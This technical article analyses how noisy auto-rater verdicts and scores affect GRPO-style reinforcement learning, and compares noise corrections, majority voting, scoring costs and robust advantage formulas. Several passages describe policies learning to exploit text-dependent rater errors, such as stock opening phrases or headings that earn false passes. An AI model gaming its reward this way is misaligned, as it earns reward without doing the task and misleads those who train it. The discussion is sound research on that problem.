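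(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

Correct responses score 1 − b on average and wrong ones score a, so the expected gap is 1 − a − b instead of 1. With both rates at 10%, the gap is 0.8. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update for the prompt shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction if the auto-rater's mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct.

GRPO's updates shrink by more than this, because the mistakes usually also widen the spread it divides by. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the factor as

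(1 − a − b) × σ / σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the correct verdicts and σ̃ that of the noisy ones. With both error rates at 10%, a prompt that the policy solves half the time keeps 80% of its average update. One that it solves one time in ten keeps 62%, and one that it solves one time in a hundred keeps only 26%.

### When a + b reaches 1

If a + b = 1, the auto-rater passes correct and wrong responses equally often, as it would if it flipped a coin (a = b = 0.5) or passed a random 90% of responses. The average update is then zero, so more training cannot help. If a + b > 1, wrong responses pass more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

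Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, using GRPO in groups of eight. They ran each answer against tests and flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the average over five runs after 1,410 steps.

| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | 1 − a − b | Problems solved |
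|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The third and fourth rows have the same expected gap, but false positives did more damage. The policy's low starting accuracy is a simpler explanation than the one Rad and colleagues give. Every passing answer was correct when there were no false positives, but only about one in six was correct with 70% false positives, because only 12.8% of all answers were correct. They connect the result to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula gives faster learning when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened.

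### One false pass among eight failures

On a prompt too hard for the policy, all eight responses may fail. If the verdicts are correct, the scores tie, so the prompt has no effect. If the auto-rater wrongly passes 10% of failing responses, 57% of such groups (1 − 0.9⁸) contain at least one false pass, and 38% contain exactly one.

When only one response in a group passes, GRPO gives it the maximum advantage of +2.65, even if the pass is an error. When the policy reliably solves a prompt and the rater wrongly fails a single response, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

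These errors cancel over many groups if the auto-rater is equally likely to pass any of the eight answers, so the danger comes from errors that depend on an answer's text. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for auto-raters when an answer merely opens with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". If the policy cannot solve a prompt, writing that phrase may be the most reliable way to earn a reward, and GRPO reinforces it at nearly full strength.

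### A lower final level or a slower climb

El Mansouri and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, allow the two error rates to differ between prompts but not between responses to one prompt. They imagine training in rounds. In each round, the policy becomes whichever policy has the highest average advantage minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of its distance from the starting model. If the starting model solves a prompt with probability p₀, the policy after the next round solves it with probability

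1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−s/β))

where s is 1/σ with correct verdicts and (1 − a − b)/σ̃ with noisy ones.

As long as a + b is below 1, s is positive, so the exponential is less than 1 and the result is above p₀. This proves that training on noisy verdicts still improves on the starting model. But noise makes s smaller, so each round ends lower than it would with correct verdicts, and the process settles at a lower level.

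How much the noise lowers the final success rate depends on β. For a prompt that the starting model solves 30% of the time, with both error rates at 10% and β at 1, a very strong penalty, the policy approaches 100% with correct verdicts but settles at about 70% with noisy ones. El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their experiments. At that value, the same reasoning gives a final success rate above 99.9%, even for the heaviest noise they tried.

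The theorem is therefore unlikely to explain the losses they measured. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% with correct verdicts and 48.38% with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5. It is more likely that the model learned more slowly from noisy verdicts and had not caught up after ten passes over the data. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that, without a penalty, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and that with a penalty, the policy settles somewhere in between. They estimate that an expected gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their runs had no penalty but stopped while the noisy ones were still behind, so they did not observe the endpoint either.

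### Correcting verdicts with estimated error rates

If the error rates are known, a simple formula makes each verdict r right on average:

corrected verdict = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the rater's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%, the correction turns a pass into 1.125 and a fail into −0.125. Correct responses pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so their corrected scores average 1 and 0 respectively.

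To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and introduced errors into half of its correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs. They then converted a reward model's scores for the answers to pass or fail and counted how often these verdicts were wrong. A reward model may detect planted errors more or less easily than the policy's own mistakes, so the estimates could be inaccurate even with plenty of data.

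The table shows the final accuracy with Dr. GRPO. The first four rows are for GSM8K and the last two for APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Policy | Reward model | a | b | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
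| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.55% | 8.68% |

The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, but their source is unclear. Subtracting the group mean cancels the −a in the formula, which leaves only the division by 1 − a − b. The experiments use one pair of rates for a whole run, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number (1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM), whether a pass is false or real.

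A constant multiplier acts like a higher learning rate, but AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, largely cancels that effect by scaling its steps to the typical size of recent gradients. The multiplier still weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Cai and colleagues also observe that such a factor amounts to a change in the learning rate or in the balance between reward and penalty. The natural comparison would be an uncorrected run with a smaller penalty, but the uncorrected runs in the table used the same penalty as the corrected ones. Llama-3.2-1B even did better with corrected noisy verdicts (71.04%, at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2) than with perfect ones (65.69%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction prevents overfitting, but the difference could also be due to chance, since each figure appears to come from a single run.

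### Why standardising cancels the correction

El Mansouri and colleagues note that the plain correction should have no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies a whole group's verdicts. Yet in their GRPO experiments, applying only the plain correction lowered accuracy from 76.47% to 72.82% with one reward model and raised it from 72.37% to 73.13% with the other. They take the drop as evidence that the correction needs a second component. But by their own argument, GRPO with the plain correction is the same algorithm as GRPO without it, so the 3.65-point drop is better read as a sign of how much results vary between runs.

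The second component replaces GRPO's divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without mistakes. It starts from the variance of the corrected verdicts and subtracts the part that random flips would have added. With this divisor, accuracy rose from 76.47% to 79.12% and from 72.37% to 75.18%, but both gains are smaller than the difference between two versions that should have been identical.

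Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. One of their methods uses the corrected verdict minus the average of the other responses' corrected verdicts. Another needs only the false-negative rate, gives each pass a weight of b and each fail a weight of b − 1, and does not subtract the group mean. In a test on mathematics problems, they set the false-negative rate at 5% for answers in ordinary formats and 45% for answers in unusual ones, with false positives at 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training, 17.6% after ordinary GRPO, 31.2% with the first method, and 31.9% with the second. These gains are large, but the error rates again contribute only a constant factor in the first method. It therefore differs from ordinary GRPO mainly in dropping the division, and knowing the rates may have mattered little.

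### Giving unbalanced groups less weight

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes S-GRPO, which starts from a similar noise model but changes the advantages in the opposite direction. The paper mainly addresses correct final answers reached through faulty reasoning, which it treats as false passes.

The paper measures the damage from one false pass by adding up how far it moves each advantage in a group of eight. Its formula gives a total of about 5.3 if the false pass is the group's only pass and about 3.5 if it is one of four, though the paper reports 5.31 and 3.32. The damage is greatest in unbalanced groups because GRPO gives the rarer verdict an advantage of larger magnitude.

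S-GRPO multiplies each group's advantages by a weight w, chosen to make them as close as possible, in average squared error, to what correct verdicts would have given. Both sets of advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average squared error is w² − 2wc + 1, where c is the correlation between them. It is smallest when w equals c. Shen and colleagues assume that false positives and false negatives are equally common, at rate a, which gives

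w = (1 − 2a) × √(t(1 − t)) / √(m(1 − m))

Here m is the share of responses that passed, and t = (m − a)/(1 − 2a) is the estimated share that should have passed. If t is below 0 or above 1, the weight is zero.

This weight equals the factor by which noise shrinks GRPO's average update. Noise-corrected GRPO divides by an estimate of this factor so that the update is the right size on average. S-GRPO multiplies by it, which reduces noise but makes the updates too small. The next table gives the advantage of a passing response in a group of eight, with both error rates at 10%.

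| Responses that passed | GRPO | Noise-corrected GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +4.68 | +1.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +2.13 | +1.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +1.13 | +0.80 |

S-GRPO is clearly safer when one of eight failures is wrongly passed, but it also gives less weight to real successes on hard prompts. At an assumed error rate of 15%, it ignores every group with exactly one pass or exactly one fail. For a prompt that the policy solves one time in eight, this would discard about 60% of the groups that contain any success, even if every verdict were correct.

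S-GRPO's assumption of equal error rates can make this worse. AceMath-7B-RM has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 39%, so on the same prompt about four in five of the answers it passes are correct. If S-GRPO were given the average of the two rates, it would discard a pass that was the only one in its group.

In the experiments with injected noise, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO when 10% of the rewards were flipped. At 20%, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. This failure to learn is not typical, since Hou's small model kept most of its gain with 30% of verdicts reversed, and Rad and colleagues' Python model still improved with far higher error rates.

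Without injected noise, S-GRPO achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks: 56.0% versus 51.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 49.7% versus 46.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 9.8% versus 8.3% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures average the three best checkpoints of each run, which favors methods whose results fluctuate. The assumed error rates, 10% for the largest model and 15% for the others, are settings that worked well in training, not measured error rates.

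### From verdicts to scores from 1 to 10

Two numbers, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, describe the errors of a pass/fail auto-rater. A ten-point scale requires 90 numbers, because each of the ten true scores has its own probabilities of receiving each possible score, and nine of those must be estimated (the tenth follows because they sum to one). There is also no single factor by which errors shrink the expected score gaps between responses, since gaps in the middle of the scale may keep their full size while those near the ends shrink.

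Converting scores to verdicts doesn't solve this. Suppose a 7 or higher counts as a pass, and the auto-rater scores one point too high on a quarter of its calls and one point too low on another quarter. In the example group, the 6s pass by mistake 25% of the time and the 7s fail by mistake 25% of the time, but the verdicts on the 5s and 8s are always right. The error rates then differ between responses to the same prompt, which the El Mansouri and Shen models both exclude. The conversion also discards the difference between a 7 and an 8.

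The flip-rate model does fit one kind of graded error. Under the rubric that Patel and colleagues use, a false veto turns any score into a 1. If the auto-rater wrongly vetoes a share v of responses regardless of their quality, a response worth q averages 1 + (1 − v)(q − 1), so every expected gap is multiplied by 1 − v. With v at 20%, the average gap between a 5 and an 8 falls from 3 points to 2.4. In practice, an auto-rater is more likely to veto borderline responses than clean ones, so the gaps between the two kinds don't all change by the same factor.

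Errors that depend on the text are a bigger obstacle. Cai and colleagues show that when mistakes depend on more than whether the response is correct, the corrected update keeps a leftover term, equal to the covariance between the auto-rater's mistakes and the parameter changes that make the response more likely. An auto-rater that scores responses higher for having headings produces such a term, and the correction cannot remove it, whatever pair of average error rates it uses.

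They also trained policies directly on an auto-rater's verdicts. All four policies had worse average results in mathematics than when they were trained with a rule-based checker. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%, whereas it reached 15.9% with the checker. Under the theory, we would expect some improvement if the auto-rater's mistakes had depended only on correctness, with a + b below 1. Either this auto-rater was worse than chance on the policy's answers, which seems unlikely, or its mistakes depended on something in the text that the policy could learn to produce.

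## Scoring each response several times: averages, majority votes and their cost

Unlike correcting verdicts for their error rates, repeated scoring does not require an estimate of those rates. The auto-rater scores each response N times, and the algorithm uses the average or the most frequent score as the reward. This reduces sampling noise but not errors the auto-rater makes consistently.

### What an average gains

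If the sampling noise in one score has variance σₑ² and the N scores are independent draws, the noise in their average has variance σₑ²/N. Suppose sampling noise is the only error in the example group, with a noise variance of 5 and a true variance of 1.25, which gives an SNR of 0.25. Scoring each response four times lowers the noise variance to 1.25, which raises the SNR to 1 and reduces the expected number of wrong signs in the group from 2.6 to 1.6.

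Rater noise multiplies the variance of a Dr. GRPO update by about 1 + 1/SNR, which is 5 with one score per response, 2 with four and 1.125 with 32. The first three extra calls therefore reduce the variance far more than the next 28.

An average of N scores has the same expected value as a single score, so the expected Dr. GRPO update is the same for every N. Under GRPO, noise reduces the weight of true differences in quality, and averaging restores part of it. As the SNR rises from 0.25 to 1, this weight rises from 45% to 71% of its noise-free value.

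But averaging cannot help GRPO when all eight responses are equally good, because the size of the scoring errors then does not affect the advantages. Averaged scores also tie less often than whole-number scores, so fewer of these groups drop out of training.

### Mean, median and majority vote

A majority vote uses the most frequent score (the mode) as the reward. In the earlier example, where a response gets an 8 on 80% of calls and a 1, through a veto, on the other 20%, the average tends to 6.6 as N grows, whereas the vote tends to 8. With only two possible scores and an odd N, the median always equals the vote.

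The table assumes that the response really deserves an 8.

| N | Vote returns 1 | Average voted score | Mean squared error of the vote | Mean squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.60 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 7.27 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.59 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 7.77 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The average is slightly more accurate at N = 3, but the majority vote is more accurate from N = 5 on. The average's squared error cannot fall below 1.96, because averaging does not remove the fixed error of −1.4 that the false vetoes cause.

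Votes can also create a fixed error. In the earlier example, a response worth 5 gets a 7 on 40% of calls, a 4 on 30% and a 3 on 30%. As the number of calls grows, the average approaches 4.9 and the median approaches 4, but the vote approaches 7.

A majority vote over many calls may also waste compute on a score that one call could provide. If an auto-rater writes its rating without reasoning first, the most frequent of many scores drawn at temperature 1 is the most probable rating, and one call at temperature 0 returns nearly the same rating.

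### Whether the minority score is an error

If the response in the table broke no rule, the 1s are mistakes, and the majority vote correctly discards them. But the auto-rater may return a 1 on a fifth of its calls because the response contains a claim that is hard to check. If a fifth of such claims are invented, four of every five similar responses should score 8 and the fifth should score 1. Their average is 6.6, so the mean is the better reward here.

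Choosing between the mean and a majority vote affects what the policy learns about risk. Suppose a doubtful claim raises the probability of a veto from 0 to 40%. The mean score falls from 8 to 5.2, which discourages such claims. A majority vote over many calls still usually returns 8, so the policy faces little penalty for doubtful claims until vetoes approach half of all calls.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides some evidence that minority scores carry information. It uses an auto-rater's probabilities for every score from 1 to 9 and tests which summary of them best picks the preferred response in a pair. One summary, the first percentile, is deliberately cautious and gives a response a low score if the auto-rater assigns even a 1% probability to low scores. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a tie counted as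 half right.

| Summary of the scores | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| First percentile | 84.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

The mean did best in every column. Across all the models, settings and prompts tested, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The first percentile beat the median in three of the four columns, which would be surprising if rare low scores were only accidents.

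Part of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. With Llama, the two responses had the same modal score in 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 69% of those. None of these results come from a veto rubric like the one Patel and colleagues use. For such a rubric, having people check a sample of the 1s would be worthwhile before choosing between the mean and the vote.

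### Training with up to 32 votes

Patel and colleagues tested majority voting in training with N = 1, 8, 16 and 32, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and MaxRL as the standard estimator. Gemini 3 Flash compared each trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with a correction for length.

MaxRL's win rate was 0.532 with one score per response (N = 1), peaked at 0.546 at N = 16, and dipped at N = 32. The average reward at the end of training rose from 7.93 at N = 1 to 8.32 at N = 8, then declined slightly.

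The win rate gain of 1.4 percentage points is too small to be firm evidence, because a win rate near one half on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Patel and colleagues report no repeated runs, so variation between training runs could also explain both the gain and the dip.

The rise in training reward does not necessarily mean the policy improved, because the reward at N = 8 is itself a voted score. If the auto-rater's stray scores are mostly low, as the veto rule makes likely, voting raises the average reward even when the policy has not changed. In the earlier example, voting raises the same response's average score from 6.6 to nearly 8.

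The voting experiment did not include GRPO, whose divisor makes it respond to noise differently. In the same setup, GRPO with a single score per response reached 0.569, so switching from MaxRL to GRPO helped more than using 16 votes per response with MaxRL. Patel and colleagues' proposed estimator also did better with one score than MaxRL did with any number. They did not test averaging the scores, which would have shown whether using a majority vote limited the gain.

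### What the extra calls cost

In the setup of Patel and colleagues, scoring every response 32 times takes 16,384 calls per step instead of 512. At about half a minute per step, a run of seven to nine hours needs roughly half a million scoring calls with one score per response and 16 million with 32. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports a smaller run, with 33,280 auto-rater calls for 260 steps of 16 prompts and eight responses per prompt. With 32 scores per response, that run would need over a million calls.

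When the auto-rater's replies are short, scoring a response k times can take much less than k times the compute. A language model has to process its whole input before it writes anything, and here the input includes the instructions, the rubric, the prompt and the response. Serving software can keep the results in memory, which is called prompt caching, and draw several replies from them. Each further score then only requires generating the reply, which is fewer than 20 tokens long in the experiments of Patel and colleagues.

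Caching reduces the cost of long reasoned verdicts much less because most of that cost comes from generating the output. The table shows the difference, using token counts and March 2026 list prices that Frohn collected. Inputs averaged 1,030 tokens. The last column assumes that the user pays only once to process the input.

| Auto-rater | Tokens written per call | Input's share of the cost | Cost of eight scores, relative to one |
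|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 51 | 76% | 2.7 times |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, high reasoning | 240 | 41% | 5.2 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 766 | 18% | 6.7 times |

Without caching, eight scores cost eight times as much as one in every row. Commercial providers may charge a reduced rate for cached input, so the actual cost would fall between the figures for free cached input and those for no caching.

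*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short scores train worse policies, using GRPO with groups of eight. Two small policies, two auto-raters and four test sets from medicine and science gave 16 comparisons. Verdict-only scoring produced the better policy in eight of them, writing a critique before each verdict did so in seven, and one was a tie. Verdict-only scoring also gave the most repeatable verdicts.

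In a third version, the model wrote the verdict before the critique, and this version did best in 12 of the 16. The critique cannot have influenced a verdict already written, so the benefit must come from the instruction to write a critique, or from chance. A training system could keep that instruction and stop the reply after the verdict to avoid generating the critique.

### More scores or more responses

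Money spent on extra scores could instead pay for extra responses. Let c_r be the cost of one response, including the cost of training on it, and c_s the cost of one score. For a fixed budget, the number of responses is inversely proportional to c_r + N × c_s. The variance of the Dr. GRPO update is roughly proportional to the variance of one observed score divided by the number of responses, so it is proportional to

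(c_r + N × c_s) × (σ_q² + σₑ²/N)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that do not depend on N, one that grows with N (N × c_s × σ_q²) and one that shrinks (c_r × σₑ²/N). Their sum is smallest when the last two are equal, which happens at

N = √( (σₑ² / σ_q²) × (c_r / c_s) )

The first ratio is 1/SNR. N must be a whole number, and going from N = 1 to N = 2 lowers the cost only if the quantity under the root exceeds 2. The table gives the best whole number.

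| SNR | A score costs four times as much as a response | Equal costs | A response costs four times as much as a score | A response costs 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For example, suppose the example group has an SNR of 1, and each response and each score takes one unit of compute. Sixteen units are enough for eight responses scored once or four responses scored three times. The variance is (1.25 + 1.25)/8 = 0.31 with eight responses and (1.25 + 0.42)/4 = 0.42 with four. Extra responses are the better use of compute because each one adds both a new score and a new text to learn from.

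Scoring each response several times is worthwhile when scores are very noisy and cost much less than responses. At an SNR of 0.25, if generating a response costs 16 times as much as scoring it once, eight scores per response give the same precision as single scoring at 42% of the cost. If the two costs are equal at the same SNR, the best choice is two scores per response, which saves only 10%.

The derivation assumes that errors are independent and have equal variance, that extra responses go to new prompts in groups of the same size, and that quality is only weakly related to any one parameter. Differences between prompts add variance that only more prompts can reduce, so the true optimum is probably lower than the formula suggests. The result does not hold exactly for GRPO, where N also changes the divisor.

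The rankings that Patel and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate for their auto-rater. In the median group, two passes over the same responses had a rank correlation of 0.59. If that also holds for the scores, sampling noise makes up about 41% of their variance, or about 0.7 times the repeatable part. A second score would be worthwhile if generating a response took about three times as much compute as scoring it, and 32 scores would be best only if it took about 1,400 times as much. Noisier groups would justify more scores, but 32 looks excessive for most.

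Caching favours repeated scoring, because the rater reads each response only once and the cost of reading can be added to c_r. Suppose a response and a full scoring call cost one unit each, and reading the input makes up three-quarters of the call. Each repeat then costs 0.25, so the cost ratio is 1.75/0.25 = 7 instead of 1. At an SNR of 1, the best N rises from 1 to 3. If the verdict is long and reading makes up only two-fifths of the call, the best N rises only to 2.

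### Errors that return on every call

With fixed errors included, the error variance of an average is σ_b² + σₑ²/N, where σ_b² is the variance of the fixed errors within the group. More calls shrink only the second term. If the auto-rater gives responses with headings an extra point, the average of 32 scores still includes the full point, and because the average is less noisy, the policy can learn more quickly to write headings.

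Another way to see the limit is to count how many independent scores the N calls are worth. If the errors of any two calls on the same response have correlation ρ, N calls reduce the error variance as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large N is, this number stays below 1/ρ. For repeated calls to one auto-rater, ρ is the fixed share of the error variance, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σₑ²). In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scores, fixed errors specific to one model and one essay accounted for 14.3% of the variance and repeat scoring for 7.8%, so ρ was about 0.65. Any number of repeats from one model was therefore worth at most about 1.5 independent scores.

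Frohn's study of student explanations shows that voting helps little when an auto-rater is already consistent. Moving from one vote to seven raised agreement with human raters (kappa) by less than 0.02 for each of four models, and the change in accuracy was not statistically significant. For GPT-5.4, seven votes raised kappa from 0.701 to 0.714, while letting the model reason briefly before answering raised it to 0.760 and cost only 23% more. Reasoning can correct an error that the rater makes consistently, which voting cannot do. However, brief reasoning lowered kappa for the two smaller GPT models.

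### Different raters instead of copies

Two different models are less likely to make the same mistake than two calls to one model. Frohn cites a study by Xue and colleagues in which five votes from one model improved agreement with human scores by less than 1% over a single call. Combining one vote from each of five different models improved agreement more, although it remained modest.

Different models still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine auto-raters, which made the panel worth only 2.18 independent raters. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open models that compared pairs of responses, which made that panel worth 3.51 independent raters. Neither the model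 family nor the prompt style explained the shared errors. By the same formula, adding more such raters would never make the first panel worth more than 2.6 independent raters, or the second more than about 5.

Neither study used a panel as a training reward. In training, differences in strictness between raters cancel if every rater scores all eight responses, but they add new noise within the group if each response goes to one randomly chosen rater. In Sunkavalli's audit, differences in strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variance, more than the model-specific errors that a panel is supposed to average out.

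Changing the auto-rater's instructions is another way to vary its errors, and it takes fewer resources. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, draws a judge prompt at random for every call so that the policy cannot adapt to one fixed prompt. This turns errors caused by the wording into sampling noise, which averaging can reduce. But if each response is scored only once, the random prompts add noise to the comparison within a group. Drawing one prompt at random for the whole group would avoid much of this noise.

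*AgentTune* also stores past scores, as many systems do to save money. Anyone who wants to score a response several times has to make sure later calls don't return the stored score.

### Spending calls where scores vary most

Some responses get nearly the same score on every call, so repeating those calls wastes money. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) propose an algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, that directs calls to the responses whose scores vary most. It first scores every response equally often to estimate the variances. For each further call, it divides a cautious upper estimate of each response's variance by the number of calls that response has already had, and scores the response with the largest result.

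They tested ROBIN-HOOD on 1,000 prompt-response pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Two models had already rated each pair 30 times on each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the algorithm drew from these stored ratings. They measured the largest error in any pair's estimated average score. For helpfulness ratings from GPT-4.1 nano, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 0.27 with 50,000 calls. Equal allocation, which gives every pair the same number of calls, had a largest error of 0.41 with 50,000 calls and 0.29 with 100,000. Across the eight combinations of model and quality, ROBIN-HOOD with half the calls matched or beat equal allocation in four and did somewhat worse in the others.

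The initial phase alone used about 20 calls per pair. That may be acceptable for a one-time evaluation, but it would rarely be practical in a training run, which generates new responses at every step. Saha and colleagues did not test their method in training.

ROBIN-HOOD also gives calls roughly in proportion to variance, which limits the largest error in any response's score. The noise in a Dr. GRPO update, however, depends mainly on the total variance across responses. Suppose two responses have noise variances of 4 and 1, and there are ten calls to divide between them. Five calls each leave variances of 0.8 and 0.2, while eight and two leave 0.5 and 0.5. The second split lowers the largest variance, but the total is 1.0 either way. Dividing the calls in proportion to the standard deviation, about seven and three, lowers the total slightly, to 0.90.

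If the first two of three votes agree, the third cannot change the majority and can be skipped. For the response that gets a 1 on 20% of calls, the first two votes agree 68% of the time, so this rule gives the same result as three votes with 2.32 calls on average. The rule biases averages, however. Making the third call only after a disagreement would raise this response's expected average from 6.6 to 6.82, because it changes how often low scores enter the average.

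### Reading the expected score from one call

When an auto-rater writes its rating as a single token, the expected score is the sum of the possible ratings, each multiplied by the probability the model gives it. For the response that gets a 7, a 4 or a 3, it is 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.9. One call gives this value, which an average of sampled scores only approximates. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) estimated the expected score by averaging about 100 sampled replies.

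Training on the expected score removes the noise from sampling a rating, but computing that score requires access to the probabilities the rater assigns to each possible rating. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which bases its scores on these probabilities, notes that several leading commercial models do not expose them. Anyone who runs an open model, as Patel and colleagues do, can read them directly.

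The rating should also fit in one token. Many models write 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, so the probability of the first token being 1 combines the probabilities of the worst score, 1, and the best, 10. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) describes the same problem with decimals such as 3.8, and restricts the model to the ratings 1 to 5 before computing the expected value. Wang, Zhang and Choi's scale from 1 to 9 also avoids this problem.

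Reasoning before the rating removes much of the benefit of using the mean. After a model writes out an argument, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one rating. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The argument itself still varies between calls, so another call could produce a different rating with nearly all the probability on it. Removing the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the mean from 72.7% to 79.3%, though GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points.

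Several training methods use these probabilities as rewards. *SERPO* (2026) trains with GRPO and scores each rubric criterion by the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". It argues that plain verdicts tie too often and shrink the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) computes its reward from the auto-rater's raw values for "Yes" and "No". *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that its score, which combines token probabilities with repeated evaluation, also works as a reward on single-turn tasks.

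These examples show that such rewards can train a policy, but not how much the policy gains from less sampling noise. Measuring that would require matched runs, one with sampled scores and one with expected scores. The closest evidence concerns finer scores in general. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became rarer and the policy did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger auto-rater.

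Fewer ties are useful only if the small differences that break them are real. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) checked this by replacing an auto-rater's probabilities with random numbers. The random numbers broke about as many ties as the real probabilities but preserved only 160 of 312 correct decisions in one test and 130 of 255 in another. The real probabilities broke ties without this loss.

Expected scores can still cause problems under GRPO. Eight equally good responses that would all have been rated 7 might instead get 7.01, 7.02, 6.99 and so on. GRPO would scale these small differences up to full-sized advantages, and a filter that discards only exactly tied groups would not remove this group.

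## Advantage formulas designed to withstand noisy scores

Repeated scoring makes each score more reliable before the algorithm uses it. The alternative is to leave the scores alone and change the advantage formula, so that one bad score has less effect on the advantages of the other responses in the group.

None of these formulas can detect a false score. If a group's scores are 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, a formula returns the same eight advantages whether the response scored 1 contains an invented fact or is an excellent answer that the auto-rater misjudged. If the 1 is a mistake, a formula can reduce its effect on the other seven advantages and limit how strongly the update discourages the misjudged response, but it can't give that response the advantage of +1.34 it would have had under GRPO if it had correctly been scored 8.

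### Ten thresholds instead of one score

Patel and colleagues designed the estimator ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization) for noisy auto-raters. It replaces each score with ten yes/no verdicts on whether the score is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. A score of 6 passes the first six thresholds and fails the other four, so the number of passes equals the score.

ODRPO then treats each threshold as a separate pass/fail reward. From each response's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), it subtracts the share of the group that passed, μₖ, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the verdicts, √(μₖ(1 − μₖ)). A response's advantage is the sum of these values over all the thresholds. In the example group with correct scores, only three thresholds affect the advantages, because the whole group passes or fails each of the others.

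| Threshold | Responses that pass | Result for a pass | Result for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 8 of 8 | 0 | none fail |
| 6 | 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 of 8 | none pass | 0 |

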